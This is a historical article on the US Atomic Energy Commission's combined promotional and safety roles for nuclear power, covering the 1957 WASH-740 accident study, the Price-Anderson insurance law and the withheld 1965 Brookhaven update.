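# The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator of nuclear power, and the reactor accident study it withheld

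## One agency for weapons, nuclear power and safety, 1946 to 1955

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency in charge of nuclear energy from January 1947 to January 1975, and it made the country's nuclear weapons throughout. From 1954 it also encouraged private companies to build nuclear power plants and licensed those plants so that they would not endanger the public. In 1957 it published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory of the worst accident a large reactor could have. Brookhaven drafted an update in 1964 and 1965, which the AEC did not release until 1973. In 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the agency and gave its promotional and safety work to separate bodies. Since 2023, writers on government oversight of artificial intelligence have used the case as a precedent.

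### The government monopoly

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August, settled a long argument over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy in favor of civilians. Five commissioners, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed, headed the agency, and in the strict sense "the Commission" meant these five. A general manager ran daily operations under them. The Act mentioned peaceful uses but ranked them below the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

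The AEC took over the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the atomic bomb, and continued its practice of hiring contractors to run them. The University of California operated the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. A consortium of eastern universities ran Brookhaven, a centre for nonmilitary research on Long Island. The Brookhaven scientists who later calculated the effects of reactor accidents were therefore employed by a contractor rather than the AEC, although the AEC funded their work.

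Under the 1946 Act, the government owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium whose atoms can be split to release energy) and the plants that made or used it, so no electricity company could own a power reactor. The AEC had no central regulatory office because the only reactors whose safety it had to judge were its own.

### Why Washington was in a hurry

Electricity supply was only a weak reason to change this. A presidential commission under William Paley warned in 1952 that world shortages of fossil fuel might become serious as early as 1975. But Mazuzan and Walker point out in *Controlling the Atom* (1984) that the country's need for nuclear electricity still seemed at least a generation away, which left time to proceed at a measured pace.

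Rivalry with other countries made developing nuclear power seem urgent. Britain was making quick progress with power reactors, and American officials worried even more that the Soviet Union would be first to show the world a useful peacetime application of atomic energy. Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, spoke in October 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would move towards the Soviet Union if it won. President Dwight Eisenhower added a moral motive that December, when he told the United Nations that the force behind the bomb could serve mankind. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, treats long-range energy needs as a less important cause of the 1954 law than prestige, technical leadership and the wish to show a benign use for atomic energy. This book and the earlier history by Mazuzan and Walker were both written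 by historians on the staff of the agency that inherited the AEC's licensing work, though Mazuzan and Walker state that the agency did not restrict their access or conclusions.

Companies were interested in nuclear power but cautious. At congressional hearings in June 1953, many asked for access to reactor data, and most witnesses thought the government would have to help with research and investment. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, went ahead that year only because the AEC paid for the reactor. Lewis Strauss, the investment banker who had just become AEC chairman, spoke in 1954 of electricity "too cheap to meter", but he meant the distant future and knew that early plants would cost far more than coal-fired ones. The government wanted firms to move quickly even though they saw no early profit, so any safety rule that added to their costs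 could look like a threat to a national goal.

### What Congress changed in 1954

Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on 30 August. The act allowed private firms to own and run reactors under an AEC licence and gave them much wider access to technical data. The government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed that rule in 1964.

Congress put the AEC's two civilian duties, promotion and safety, in a single clause. The AEC was to run a programme "to encourage widespread participation" in developing and using atomic energy for peaceful purposes, as far as national defence and "the health and safety of the public" allowed. Read literally, the clause makes safety a limit on promotion, but Congress said almost nothing about where that limit lay. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of reactor hazards in the legislative record, and little worry in Congress or the AEC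 about whether the agency could manage them.

In the licensing sections, Congress also directed the AEC to regulate the first power plants lightly, as the agency itself preferred. A full commercial licence, under section 103, required a finding that a type of reactor had "practical value", which the AEC and its congressional overseers took to mean that it could compete on cost with other sources of energy. No reactor could yet do so, and the AEC therefore licensed the early power reactors under section 104, which covered research and demonstration. In that section, Congress told the AEC to impose "the minimum amount of such regulations and terms of license" that would let it meet its obligations to defence and public safety.

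A company first applied to the AEC for a construction permit, and after building the plant it applied for a licence to load fuel and operate. The AEC would grant a conditional permit before the company had settled every technical question, provided there was "reasonable assurance" that it could build the plant without undue risk to the public. This let designers learn as they went, but the AEC might have to decide the hardest safety questions after the company had spent most of its money.

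Members of Congress had considered separate agencies for promotion and safety. Mazuzan and Walker regard the reasons for combining them as compelling at the time: few people understood reactors, two agencies would have competed for the same experts, and a separate regulator might have prevented an industry from developing. Those reasons would weaken as experts became less scarce and the technology matured. Walker later judged the arrangement more harshly, calling the AEC's roles in weapons, promotion and safety "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". He writes that the AEC gradually damaged its credibility on safety by giving precedence to weapons and promotion.

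### Why a reactor that is switched off can still melt

The danger that the AEC had to regulate comes from the way a reactor makes heat. When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it can split, or fission, and release more neutrons that split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Mazuzan and Walker estimate that one pound of uranium-235 would give off about ten million kilowatt-hours of heat if every atom in it split. In a typical power reactor, the uranium is held as ceramic pellets inside long metal tubes, and bundles of these tubes make up the core. A coolant flows past the tubes and carries off the heat to make steam. The designs that came to dominate in the United States use ordinary water as the coolant. Control rods made of neutron-absorbing material stop the chain reaction when they enter the core.

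The fragments of the split nuclei are called fission products, and many of them are intensely radioactive. They build up in the fuel as the reactor runs. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland, and strontium-90 and caesium-137 can contaminate land for decades. A water-cooled commercial reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its uranium is too dilute, so the main threat to people outside the plant is the escape of this radioactive material.

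Fission products also give off heat as they decay, and control rods have no effect on that. A reactor that has run for months still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of its full heat in the first seconds after shutdown, a little over 1 per cent an hour later, and around half of 1 per cent after a day. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its core gives off some 200 megawatts just after shutdown and around 15 megawatts a day later. If the cooling water drains away, through a broken pipe for example, the fuel keeps heating itself. The metal tubes burst and react with steam, adding more heat, and eventually the fuel melts, which engineers call a core melt.

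Designers gave water-cooled plants two main defences against a meltdown. An emergency core cooling system uses pumps, tanks and pipes to flood the core with water when the normal supply fails, to keep the core from melting. Containment is a strong, sealed building or shell around the reactor, meant to hold in radioactive material that has escaped from the fuel and the cooling pipes. Distance was an older defence. The Manhattan Project had put its big plutonium reactors at Hanford, in an empty part of Washington State, partly for the isolation. An electricity company wanted its plant near its customers, so it had to rely more on equipment.

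### Who judged safety inside the AEC

The five commissioners made the final decisions on licences and also set the budget and goals of the reactor programme. The chairman was their spokesman, but each had one vote and equal authority. One commissioner, Willard Libby, told his colleagues early in 1955 that the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

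Under the commissioners, the general manager was responsible for both promotion and regulation. The Division of Reactor Development, set up in 1949, worked on promotion. It paid for experimental reactors and assessed companies' bids for aid under the Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which the AEC announced in January 1955. The program offered free research in AEC laboratories, subsidies for further research and a seven-year waiver of charges for the use of government fuel.

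The division also controlled most safety research. In one series of experiments, engineers at the Idaho test station deliberately let the power of a small boiling-water reactor, BORAX-I, surge until part of the core melted. They confirmed that steam forming in the water damped the chain reaction. Such results were useful to the staff who reviewed licences, but they could only ask for information and had no say in which experiments the division ran. Mazuzan and Walker report much cooperation between the two staffs, and attribute the arrangement to the priority the Commission gave to building an industry.

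The regulatory staff, who wrote safety rules and reviewed applications, were new and few in number. Harold Price, an agency lawyer, began assembling the rules in late 1954. By the end of 1955 he headed a Division of Civilian Application, which both issued licences and helped companies to enter the business. The group that examined reactor hazards had started in April 1955 under Alfonso Tammaro, the assistant general manager for research and industrial development, who said he needed the extra duty "like I need a hole in the head". When the group moved to Price's division, it consisted of one engineer, one physicist and two secretaries. A year later it had fourteen professionals. The regulatory staff remained in the general manager's office until 1961, when the AEC separated them and had their director report straight to the commissioners, according to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy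 Commission*.

Price's rules on guarding reactor fuel are an example of minimum regulation in practice. His first draft required licensees to keep double-entry accounts, measure shipments and take physical inventories. The commissioners found it too exacting, and the next version left out the detailed requirements. Price argued that a licensee would protect such costly material out of self-interest, and that the AEC need not care "whether he keeps the records on the back of an envelope". Strauss objected that an enemy might gather enough for a weapon, but the AEC adopted the looser rule anyway. An agency willing to loosen its rules on bomb material, which it had guarded closely since 1947, was unlikely to be stricter about hazards it understood less well.

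The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time experts, provided outside advice. It grew out of a committee that the physicist Edward Teller had chaired from 1947, and that impatient colleagues nicknamed the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". Teller had designers imagine the worst possible accident and show how they had guarded against it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one that was still plausible, and if it succeeded, it judged the analysis inadequate. This was a sensible approach without operating experience, but it gave no estimate of how likely any accident was. The ACRS could only advise, and it was less clearly independent of the staff from 1956 to 1957, when its chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, also served as Price's deputy for hazards evaluation.

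### The Joint Committee as overseer

Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators, nine representatives and its own expert staff. The committee's formal powers were exceptional. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to it, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that the committee was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with authority over legislation, and that it worked in great secrecy with exclusive access to information.

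The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was a weak check on reactor safety because its members wanted reactors at least as much as the AEC did. They had written the 1954 Act. At their first annual hearing on the industry, early in 1955, they pressed the agency to keep licensing simple and quick. Their main complaint about Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, was that he relied too heavily on private firms and moved too slowly. In 1956 two members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, which narrowly failed. Because the committee had sole jurisdiction, members of Congress who doubted the programme had no other committee with the same legal claim to the AEC's files.

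The Joint Committee sometimes insisted on caution. In 1954 Strauss asked it to drop the requirement that individual reactor operators be licensed, which he considered a needless burden. Two members, Carl Hinshaw and John Bricker, refused, arguing that a wrong move at the controls could endanger a whole community, and Congress kept the requirement. But members could intervene in this way only if they knew what to ask, and the AEC did not routinely give even the committee the safety recommendations of its staff and the ACRS on proposed plants.

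### Classified and unpublished

The AEC did not need a secrecy law to keep those recommendations from outsiders. The law restricts disclosure of classified information on security grounds, and in the 1954 Act Congress defined a special category of it, Restricted Data, that covered weapon design, the production of bomb material and the use of such material "in the production of energy". Reactor data were therefore secret until the AEC declassified them. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death, and an employee who knowingly passed them to an unauthorised person risked a fine of up to $2,500. The AEC was to declassify whatever it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", so fear of alarming the public was not a ground for keeping data classified. Buck writes that the agency had declassified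 most of its literature on reactor technology by 1955.

The AEC could withhold unclassified documents for reasons unrelated to security. In 1956 it opened a public reading room in Washington for licensing records, but it treated the staff's safety analyses and the ACRS reports as internal papers, and it closed the meetings at which the Commission decided on applications. A citizen had thirty days after a new plant received its permit to request a hearing, and had little information on which to base an objection. Officials could have released unclassified papers at any time without a declassification review, but until the Freedom of Information Act took effect in 1967, outsiders had little legal means of forcing them to do so.

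Denying that a document exists is different from keeping it secret. An agency can refuse to release a secret report while acknowledging that it exists, and it can also deny having a report that no secrecy law protects.

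## The first accident study and the insurance law, 1956 to 1961

The AEC's first public fight over an unclassified safety report began in the summer of 1956 and concerned a reactor near Detroit. Congress responded in 1957 by making such reports public, in the same law that limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. It had the AEC's first accident study, WASH-740, when it voted.

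### A fast reactor on Lake Erie

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, president of Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a 100-megawatt nuclear plant at Lagoona Beach, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to use a fast breeder reactor. Unlike most reactors, a fast reactor does not use water or another material to slow its neutrons. A breeder uses spare neutrons to turn uranium-238, which does not readily fission, into plutonium, so it can make at least as much fuel as it consumes. The coolant was to be liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

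The AEC had run only one breeder, a small experimental reactor called EBR-I at its Idaho station. Part of the reactor's core had melted on 29 November 1955. The operators were cutting the coolant flow while slowly raising the power, in a test they knew might damage the fuel. Mazuzan and Walker relate that the operator misunderstood a signal and lowered the control rods with a slow motor, until a scientist noticed and triggered the fast shutdown. The episode took about two seconds. The fuel rods bowed as they heated and the chain reaction sped up, whereas steam had damped the reaction in the BORAX-I experiments.

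The ACRS reviewed the Fermi design on 3 June 1956 and wrote to Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, three days later. It found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. It also doubted that experiments would settle the matter before the company's planned start-up, around 1959 or 1960. Some members wanted a full prototype built at a remote site first. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who had led the detailed review, was more hopeful than most of his colleagues. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard, and that the commissioners, who ran the programme, should then weigh its national importance and "decide what probability of an accident they are willing to accept".

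### The permit and the withheld letter

Part of the letter became public at a budget hearing. On 28 June Strauss, the AEC chairman, let slip to a House appropriations subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking at Lagoona Beach on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Commissioner Murray read the ACRS's conclusions into the subcommittee's record to support the AEC's request for more research money.

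The Joint Committee had not heard of the letter and demanded a copy. Harold Price, who headed the licensing staff, wanted to refuse because he regarded such reports as internal while a permit was pending. The commissioners sent the letter on 13 July but asked the committee to treat it as "administratively confidential", and the committee returned it. Fields refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. The AEC based its argument on the privacy of advice within the executive branch, not on security classification. It could not have denied that the letter existed after Murray's testimony. It released the text on 9 October, two months after issuing the permit.

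Price's staff accepted the ACRS's list of unsolved problems but expected the company to solve them before it applied for an operating licence. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit; Murray voted against. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that they would not normally do so "unless we were satisfied that the reasonable safety requirements had been met". He argued that waiting might delay a very important programme, and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. At his urging, the commission stressed the word "conditional" in the permit and the press release. The other three commissioners refused Murray's request that the release mention the divided vote.

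McCullough, the ACRS chairman, told the commissioners on 1 August that his views had not changed. But a week later he wrote to his colleagues that the Commission had not gone against their advice, since it had tied the project to further experiments. The weakness of the two-step procedure was that the company would have built the plant by the time the experiments were finished. Three trade unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the Fermi reactor's core melted in October 1966, with no known harm to the public.

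Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings. He ordered a study of its licensing methods and said he would ask Congress to consider splitting the agency in two. The AEC and the industry badly wanted a law on accident insurance, which gave him leverage.

### The insurance gap

While the government owned every reactor, it could bear its own losses, but a private owner could not. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1954 that damage from a major accident might exceed the assets of the company responsible or of its insurer. American insurers responded by forming three pools, which by May 1956 could together offer about $60 million of cover for each plant. No other industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

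Power companies said this was not enough. Consolidated Edison, which was planning a plant at Indian Point near New York City, said it would build the reactor but would not load the fuel until someone solved the problem. McCune later warned that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago.

Anderson had run an insurance agency before he entered Congress, and he favoured $500 million of government cover on top of the private insurance. His staff director, James Ramey, had proposed the figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion, and Anderson thought a ceiling would reassure members who worried about the budget. The AEC wanted no limit on the government's cover. Price testified in May 1956 that there was "no sound basis" for any particular number.

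Commissioner Libby undercut this position at the same hearings by estimating that if a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat released all its fission products, it would cause between $50 million and $200 million in property damage. Anderson asked why $560 million would not then be nearly complete cover. In June Fields sent the committee higher estimates, up to $900 million for a plant generating 200 megawatts of electricity, but the committee kept its ceiling. The bill then stalled while the parties fought over whether the government should build reactors itself. In July Anderson asked the AEC for a thorough study of the damage a runaway reactor could do, with every assumption explained.

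### What WASH-740 assumed

Price and his deputy, Frank Pittman, outlined the study in August 1956. They warned that on many points the available information would allow "little more than" intelligent guesses. Kenneth Downes, an engineer and physicist at Brookhaven, directed the work. The commissioners received the AEC report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, on 15 March 1957, ten days before the new insurance hearings opened. It soon became known by its document number, WASH-740. The AEC published the report. It had told Brookhaven that it hoped to issue updates from time to time, but it withheld the one drafted in 1965.

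The study assumed a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for between 100 and 200 megawatts of electricity. The reactor was in a containment building near a large body of water, 2,000 feet from the edge of the site and about thirty miles from a major city. The accident occurred after 180 days of operation, when the fuel held nearly its full stock of fission products. Brookhaven assumed three releases and calculated the effects of each on people and property outside the site, but did not work out how pipes, pumps or operators might fail and cause them.

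| Case | Assumed release | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All fission products leave the core, but none leave the containment | None likely in the best conditions | None likely in the best conditions |
| 2 | All the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine, and 1 per cent of the strontium, reach the air | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| 3 | Half of all the fission products reach the air | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

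In the first case, the public's losses would come from evacuation and from being kept off nearby land. In the third case, property damage would range from $500,000 to about $7 billion.

The estimates ranged widely because they depended on how the radioactive cloud behaved. Brookhaven calculated the second and third cases for dry and rainy weather, by day and by night, and for two distributions of particle size. Libby had explained in 1956 that rain washes material out of the air, so the ground close to the plant receives more and places farther away receive less. With half the fission products in the air, the estimated deaths ranged from none to 3,400. The 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion that people later quoted together are each the top of a range, and they need not all belong to the same accident.

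The authors chose pessimistic values wherever they were very unsure, but they called the numbers "rough approximations" and said that some combinations of weather and other extreme conditions could cause more damage than their worst case. They also left out harm to the plant and its workers.

An older AEC rule shows how much depended on the containment. In 1948 the predecessor of the ACRS had set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. The rule assumed that half the fission products escaped, as did Brookhaven's third case, which showed what might follow if the containment failed. It placed the boundary where a person would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe whole-body dose. For a reactor of 500 megawatts, or 500,000 kilowatts, the formula gives about seven miles. The plant in WASH-740 had less than half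 a mile and relied on its containment instead.

### The guess about likelihood

WASH-740 called the probability of a catastrophe "exceedingly low", but added that no one knew how low and that probably no one ever would. Mazuzan and Walker describe three ways its authors tried to estimate the probability.

Reactors had run since 1942 with a very good safety record, but there had been too few of them, over too short a time, to show how often a rare accident would happen. WASH-740 warned that a long run without accidents might even make operators complacent, and that ageing plants might develop faults no designer had foreseen.

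Next they considered assigning a probability to each thing that could cause or prevent an accident and combining the results, as analysts would do in the 1970s. They could list factors that reduced the risk, such as the containment between the core and the public and the tendency of most water-cooled reactors to slow down as they heated up. They could also list factors that increased it, such as high-pressure systems that might burst and hot metal that might react violently with water. But they had no reliable values for the calculation.

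That left the judgement of experts. Many of those whom Brookhaven approached declined, either because they thought the question had no answer or because a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. A few gave rough estimates for one reactor running for one year, a unit now called a reactor-year:

- For an accident that badly damaged the core but released nothing outside the reactor vessel, they guessed between one in 100 and one in 10,000.
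- If fission products escaped from the vessel but stayed inside the containment, the range was one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.
- For a major release to the outside air, it was one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

The highest and lowest guesses for the likelihood of a major release differ by a factor of 10,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the highest would mean one such accident every thousand years on average, and the lowest one every ten million years. Nobody had derived either figure from failure rates or test results, and WASH-740 said the estimates had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

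WASH-740 nevertheless used the guesses to compare reactor accidents with car accidents. It took the most pessimistic guess, assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths in each accident, and got an average of three deaths a year. For the American population of the time, this gave each person about one chance in 50 million per year of dying in a reactor accident, against one in 5,000 for a car accident. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a guessed accident frequency, and if the true frequency were a hundred times higher, the risk would be too. The average also hides the difference between thousands of separate car crashes and 3,000 deaths in one place. The calculations of damage were better founded, since they used measured properties of radioactive material and known behaviour of the atmosphere, although they too depended on an assumption, the amount of material released.

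Strauss presented the study to the Joint Committee on 25 March 1957. He and Libby had agreed beforehand to stress that the accidents were hypothetical. Strauss testified that experts thought a major accident exceedingly unlikely, and that the study showed why Congress should pass the insurance bill.

### $560 million against $7 billion

Under the bill a reactor owner would buy the private cover available, about $60 million, and the government would pay for damage beyond that up to another $500 million. The bill capped the combined liability of the owner and the firms that had designed, built or supplied the plant at the total, $560 million. That sum would pay for 8 per cent of the $7 billion in damage given in WASH-740. If claims exceeded the limit, a court could divide the money among the victims, and Congress could vote more.

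The ceiling on cover predated the study, which did not change it. Mazuzan and Walker observe that WASH-740 supported the AEC's original case for unlimited cover, because it declined to name a maximum loss. By then the commissioners cared more about getting a bill passed than about its terms.

Critics asked why an industry that called itself safe needed such a law. Congressman Chet Holifield, the only Joint Committee member to dissent, had pointed out in 1956 that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk. He thought limited liability would encourage companies to gamble with public safety, and he wanted reactors built at isolated government sites. Supporters answered that a low probability did not make the possible loss any smaller. On the most pessimistic of the expert guesses, even a $7 billion accident would cost an average of only $70,000 per reactor-year, well below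 the $250,000 a year that insurers proposed to charge the Dresden plant for liability insurance. But a single accident could still ruin a company, whatever the average cost, and the insurers had together promised at most $60 million.

The insurers also had no record of losses from which to set a price. They promised to return a large part of the premiums after ten years if no sizeable claims came in. Their reluctance showed that nobody, including the AEC, could supply good enough evidence to price the risk, but it did not prove that reactors were dangerous. The law shifted much of the financial risk from the companies to taxpayers and, for damages above $560 million, to the people who might be hurt.

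### Public reports and compulsory hearings

Anderson used the bill to get the reforms he had wanted since the Fermi dispute. His amendments made the ACRS a permanent body under the law and required it to review every application for a power reactor and publish its report. They also required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application. The AEC had opposed all of these changes. Fields warned that published reports would be less candid and that hearings would cause delay, but he advised the commissioners to accept the amendments for the sake of the insurance, and they did.

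The debate in the House lasted two hours, and its leaders had trouble keeping a quorum. Holifield proposed barring the AEC from issuing a licence after an unfavourable ACRS report. The House rejected his proposal by a wide margin and passed the bill on a voice vote. President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Congressman Melvin Price, on 2 September 1957.

Under the new law the AEC could no longer withhold the ACRS's conclusions about a plant, as it had tried to do in 1956, though the ACRS could still only advise. The public still learned less than Anderson had hoped. The ACRS's published letters gave the agreed conclusions of ten to fifteen experts, and Mazuzan and Walker call them bland and usually short of detail. The regulatory staff's longer analyses stayed internal. Applicants settled their differences with the staff and the ACRS in private before the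 hearing, and up to the summer of 1962 no member of the public contested any application except the one for the Fermi plant.

### Reorganisation inside the AEC

Anderson did not carry out his threat to split the agency. Price and the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, had prepared the case against a split late in 1956. They argued that a separate regulator would lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories and struggle to recruit good engineers, who wanted to work among other scientists. They also thought one body should balance safety against the benefits of a new source of energy. David Toll, who wrote the Joint Committee's study, largely agreed for the time being.

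The AEC made smaller changes instead. In December 1957 it took the work of helping companies away from Price's division, which became the Division of Licensing and Regulation and still reported to the general manager. Two years later it created an assistant general manager for regulation and safety. The new post raised regulation's formal rank, but Price now needed another official's agreement before he could take an issue to the commissioners.

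Loren Olson, a commissioner who had earlier been the AEC's general counsel, proposed a bigger change in 1961, removing regulation from the general manager's control. He wrote that the general manager, with thirteen officers reporting to him, could no longer give regulation the attention it needed, and that officials with promotional duties should not supervise regulators. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, replied that the plan was premature and would duplicate staff and burden the commissioners. The commissioners approved it anyway, and in March 1961 Price became director of regulation, in charge of licensing, inspection and health and safety, and reported directly to the Commission. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the commissioners also feared that Congress might impose something worse, perhaps two agencies, if they did nothing, a motive Olson's report left out.

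Two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, called for a separate regulatory agency in a University of Michigan study published the same month. The Joint Committee's staff thought this too extreme at such an early stage of the technology, and President John Kennedy said there was a "fair balance today" between development and regulation. The reorganisation removed the general manager from the regulators' chain of command, but the same five commissioners still headed both sides of the agency. It also left safety research with the Division of Reactor Development, so Price's staff still depended on the promotional side for much of the evidence they needed to judge a reactor.

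## What the Brookhaven update calculated, 1964 to early 1965

The AEC reopened WASH-740 because of the insurance law, the Price-Anderson Act, which let it offer government cover only to reactors it licensed before 1 August 1967. In 1963 the Jersey Central Power and Light Company asked how that date would affect its planned Oyster Creek plant, which it did not expect to finish until 1968. The AEC's general counsel thought a construction permit granted before the deadline would be enough, but the agency asked Congress for a short amendment to remove any doubt.

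### Holifield's question

The coal industry objected. Coal producers, railroads, makers of mining equipment and the miners' union had helped form the National Coal Policy Conference in 1959, which campaigned against federal support for nuclear power. In March 1964 John Saylor, a congressman from the coalfields of western Pennsylvania, introduced a rival bill that would deny cover to any plant without an operating licence by the deadline. He argued that taxpayers had no reason to insure reactors if they were as safe as the nuclear industry and the AEC claimed.

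Chet Holifield opposed Saylor's bill, although he had dissented from the original insurance law and still had doubts about it. At a hearing on the AEC's amendment, he questioned James Ramey, a former staff director of the Joint Committee who was now one of the AEC's five commissioners. Holifield wanted assurance that the country still needed the insurance programme. He then asked "quite casually" (Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992) whether the AEC would "update the Brookhaven Study on reactor hazards" before it sought an extension, and Ramey said it would.

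The regulatory staff took charge of the project and asked Brookhaven to do the technical work, as in 1957. Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, chaired the AEC's steering committee, as he had for the first study. Beck was a physicist who had worked on uranium enrichment for the Manhattan Project and later ran the physics department at North Carolina State College, where he won approval for the country's first university research reactor. Harold Price, his superior, was a lawyer and generally left technical questions to him. At Brookhaven, Kenneth Downes again directed the study, with a team of ten scientists. In July 1964 the laboratory promised to try to finish in three months.

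Beck's committee met on 5 August and agreed that the report should have "a maximum degree of objectivity". Its members also worried that too much pessimism might turn the public against nuclear energy and that too little might look like a whitewash. Some expected milder results than in 1957 because engineers had learned from seven more years of running reactors and had improved containment and emergency equipment.

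### The accident that Brookhaven assumed

Downes described the accident model at a meeting on 16 December 1964. It assumed a reactor that could generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The core melted and dropped to the bottom of the pressure vessel, the thick steel tank around it. Within three hours the temperature there passed 800 degrees Celsius, at which steel loses most of its strength. Emergency core cooling and all the other equipment meant to limit an accident once it had begun, which the AEC called engineered safeguards, failed. Finally, something tore a large hole in the containment, and the radioactive material escaped into the air.

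In 1957 Brookhaven had assumed that half the fission products escaped. The new model set out a sequence of events, but Downes's team did not estimate how likely any of them was. Downes had explained to the steering committee that the team's task was to calculate the consequences of the worst imaginable accident, which he defined as "the most pessimistic" one "that cannot be shown false". A safeguard could therefore reduce the calculated damage only if someone could prove that it would work. Downes warned that with larger reactors this rule would produce "very horrible results".

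No company was yet building a plant as large as the one in the model. The Atomic Energy Commission's annual report for 1964 (1965) listed the start of construction at San Onofre in California, Connecticut Yankee and Oyster Creek among the year's highlights. Walker gives their electrical ratings as 375, 550 and 515 megawatts. Three other commercial plants, already operating, were larger than the one in WASH-740. Brookhaven's calculations were for the next generation of reactors, and within ten years American companies were running 1,000-megawatt plants.

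### How much more radioactive material

A reactor makes fission products in proportion to the heat it produces. The reactor in WASH-740 produced 500 megawatts of heat and the one in the update about 3,000, so the larger reactor made fission products about six times as fast.

Whether it also held six times as much of a given fission product depends on the half-life, the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays. After a reactor has run steadily for a time t, the amount of a fission product with half-life T is proportional to

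P × (1 − e^(−0.693 t/T)),

where P is the heat output. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days. After 180 days of running, the period Brookhaven assumed in 1957, iodine decays as fast as the reactor makes it. The expression in brackets is then almost exactly 1, and running longer adds nothing. The larger reactor would therefore hold six times as much iodine.

Caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years, so very little of it decays while the fuel is in the reactor. The expression in brackets is 0.011 after 180 days and 0.045 after two years. If the fuel in the larger reactor had run for two years on average, it would hold four times as much caesium per megawatt as the fuel in the 1957 case, and 24 times as much in total. If it had run for the same 180 days, it would hold six times as much in total, the same factor as for iodine. The reactor's size alone therefore made the threat from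 short-lived material six times as great, and longer running could add much more to the long-lived contamination of land.

### The results and the figures people repeat

Brookhaven completed a draft on consequences in late January 1965. The draft described the assumptions but contained no damage figures, which the scientists put in a separate document that they planned to publish later. They estimated that the accident could leave significant levels of radioactivity over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres and cause $17 billion in damage. Downes had told the December meeting that the contaminated area could be as large as Pennsylvania, which covers about 119,000 square kilometres, near the upper end of that range. The $560 million available under the Price-Anderson Act would have paid for about 3 per cent of the damage.

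The estimate of 45,000 deaths came from an earlier stage of the work. Brookhaven soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because the numbers were very uncertain and would provoke a highly emotional reaction. The table compares the update's upper figures with those of 1957.

| | WASH-740 (1957) | 1965 update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat output of the reactor | 500 megawatts | About 3,000 megawatts | 6 |
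| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000, left out of the draft | 13 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | No figure in Walker's account | – |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion | 2.4 |

Wellock (2021), a historian at the agency that inherited the AEC's licensing work, says in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the update's results were worse "simply because power reactors were larger and produced more fission products". Reactor size could account for most of the thirteenfold rise in deaths, because deaths can rise faster than the size of the release. Suppose that the dose under a radioactive cloud falls in proportion to the distance raised to the power 1.5. A release six times as large would then give a lethal dose about 3.3 times as far away. The cloud also widens as it travels, so the area with lethal doses would grow about elevenfold, and so would the number of deaths if people lived evenly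 across it. This calculation is much cruder than Brookhaven's method.

The estimate of 45,000 deaths came from the project, but Brookhaven dropped it before completing its draft, and the AEC never issued a final report. Later writers have often treated the number as a finding of a completed report. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, writes that Brookhaven finished the update in 1965 and found that up to 45,000 people could die, with property damage "many times worse" than in WASH-740. This also overstates the property damage, which was about two and a half times the 1957 figure.

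A figure of 100,000 injuries also circulates. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* attributes 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage to "an updated 1965 issue of the report", but no such issue appeared that year. The portal cites no document for the injuries, the draft contained no casualty figures, and Walker, who worked from the AEC's own files, gives no injury estimate for the update. The number may come from the working papers that the AEC released in 1973, but it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed until someone identifies the paper.

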